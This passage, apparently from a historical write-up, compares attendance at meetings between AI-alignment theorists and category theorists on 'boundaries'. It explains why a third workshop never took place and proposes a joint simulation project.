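The table compares the meetings for which names are available. "No record" means that the published names are incomplete and don't include the person.

| Person | Online summit, May 2021 | Austin, February 2024 | Berkeley, April 2024 | ACT2Infer, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Organiser and speaker | Yes | No record | No |
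| Garrabrant | Organiser and speaker | Yes | No record | No |
| Spivak | Organiser and speaker | No | Possibly | Organiser |
| Libkind | Speaker | No | Yes | Organiser |
| Toby Smithe | Speaker | No | No record | Yes |
| Baltieri | No record | Yes | Organiser | No |
| Goldstein | No record | Yes | No record | Yes |
| Zhu | No record | Yes | No record | Yes |

Three years before the boundaries workshops, Critch and Garrabrant organised a meeting with Spivak and heard Libkind lecture. The 2024 workshops may have separated people who had already met. Critch and Garrabrant went to Austin and Libkind went to Berkeley, so the second meeting had to build a mathematical vocabulary without any known help from the alignment theorists who had worked with Topos before.

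The Topos meetings lasted longer as a series, running twice over about 21 months with the same host and moderator, while the two boundaries workshops were about ten weeks apart and then stopped. It is less clear whether the Topos meetings did more to keep the two fields together. Several of the 2021 summit's category theorists later spoke at the Topos Colloquium, including David Jaz Myers in 2022, Elena Di Lavore and Mario Román in 2024, and John Baez in 2025. None of the summit's alignment speakers is on the colloquium's programme. Topos seems to have kept in good contact with category theorists, as expected of a category theory institute.

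### Why nobody held a third workshop

Miyazono estimated that no single conference would have drawn most of the Berkeley participants, which made it hard to attach a third workshop to one. This difficulty was probably not decisive, since Libkind and Spivak gathered ten people for ACT2Infer five months later without a conference nearby. Many of the April participants worked at Topos, so a small meeting there would have needed few travel grants.

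The bigger problem was that few people attended both workshops. Someone from the Austin workshop could have told the Berkeley group which definitions the alignment theorists had already rejected and what they needed from a new one, but the only people known to have attended both were busy running the second. The organizers of a third workshop would again have had to choose between the alignment theorists, who had missed most of the mathematics, and the mathematicians, who had missed most of the safety discussion.

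More money could have solved the moderation problem. Miyazono, standing in for Dalrymple, had to both run the discussion and judge the mathematics. These were separate jobs at the 2021 summit, where Sabien's expertise was in how groups work, and Critch, Garrabrant and Spivak could handle the content. Hirsh considered that summit very successful, but even with a good facilitator, he noticed that people who left their microphones on talked over those who politely muted theirs, and that two people sometimes took over a group's conversation. He wanted more structure in the small groups.

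Di Lavore and Román found that category theory lets researchers check their work, because a construction either satisfies a definition or it doesn't. This works only after people have agreed on the definition, which the Berkeley participants hadn't. Di Lavore and Román also warn that a group can follow a precise question for days without getting any closer to its goal. Sharing goals with the other participants helped them avoid this. In Berkeley, Dalrymple wasn't there to remind the group of its goal.

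The biggest obstacle was that nobody had agreed to organise the next workshop. Miyazono wrote that he would be happy for others to take over, and joked that he had said the same before the first and second workshops. He was running a new organisation, Dalrymple was running a research programme, and Baltieri and Brendan Fong had discussed a continuation with Miyazono but gone no further. Libkind and Spivak had other work too, but bringing people together to turn ideas into mathematics is a large part of what Topos does, and no institution had the same reason to keep a boundaries workshop going.

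A project that needed both groups might also have helped. ACT2Infer had one, because restating active inference in category theory takes people who know each subject. A comparable project on boundaries would be to run Beck and Ramstead's algorithm on a simulated cell, damage the cell in various ways, and check whether Critch's infiltration measure, applied to the boundary the algorithm found, rises when the damage is worse. The project would need an active inference researcher to run the detection properly and an alignment theorist to decide which kinds of damage a safety rule ought to catch. It would probably take longer than the one month Lakin had budgeted for each of his "cooks", but nobody would have to settle the definition of a boundary first.
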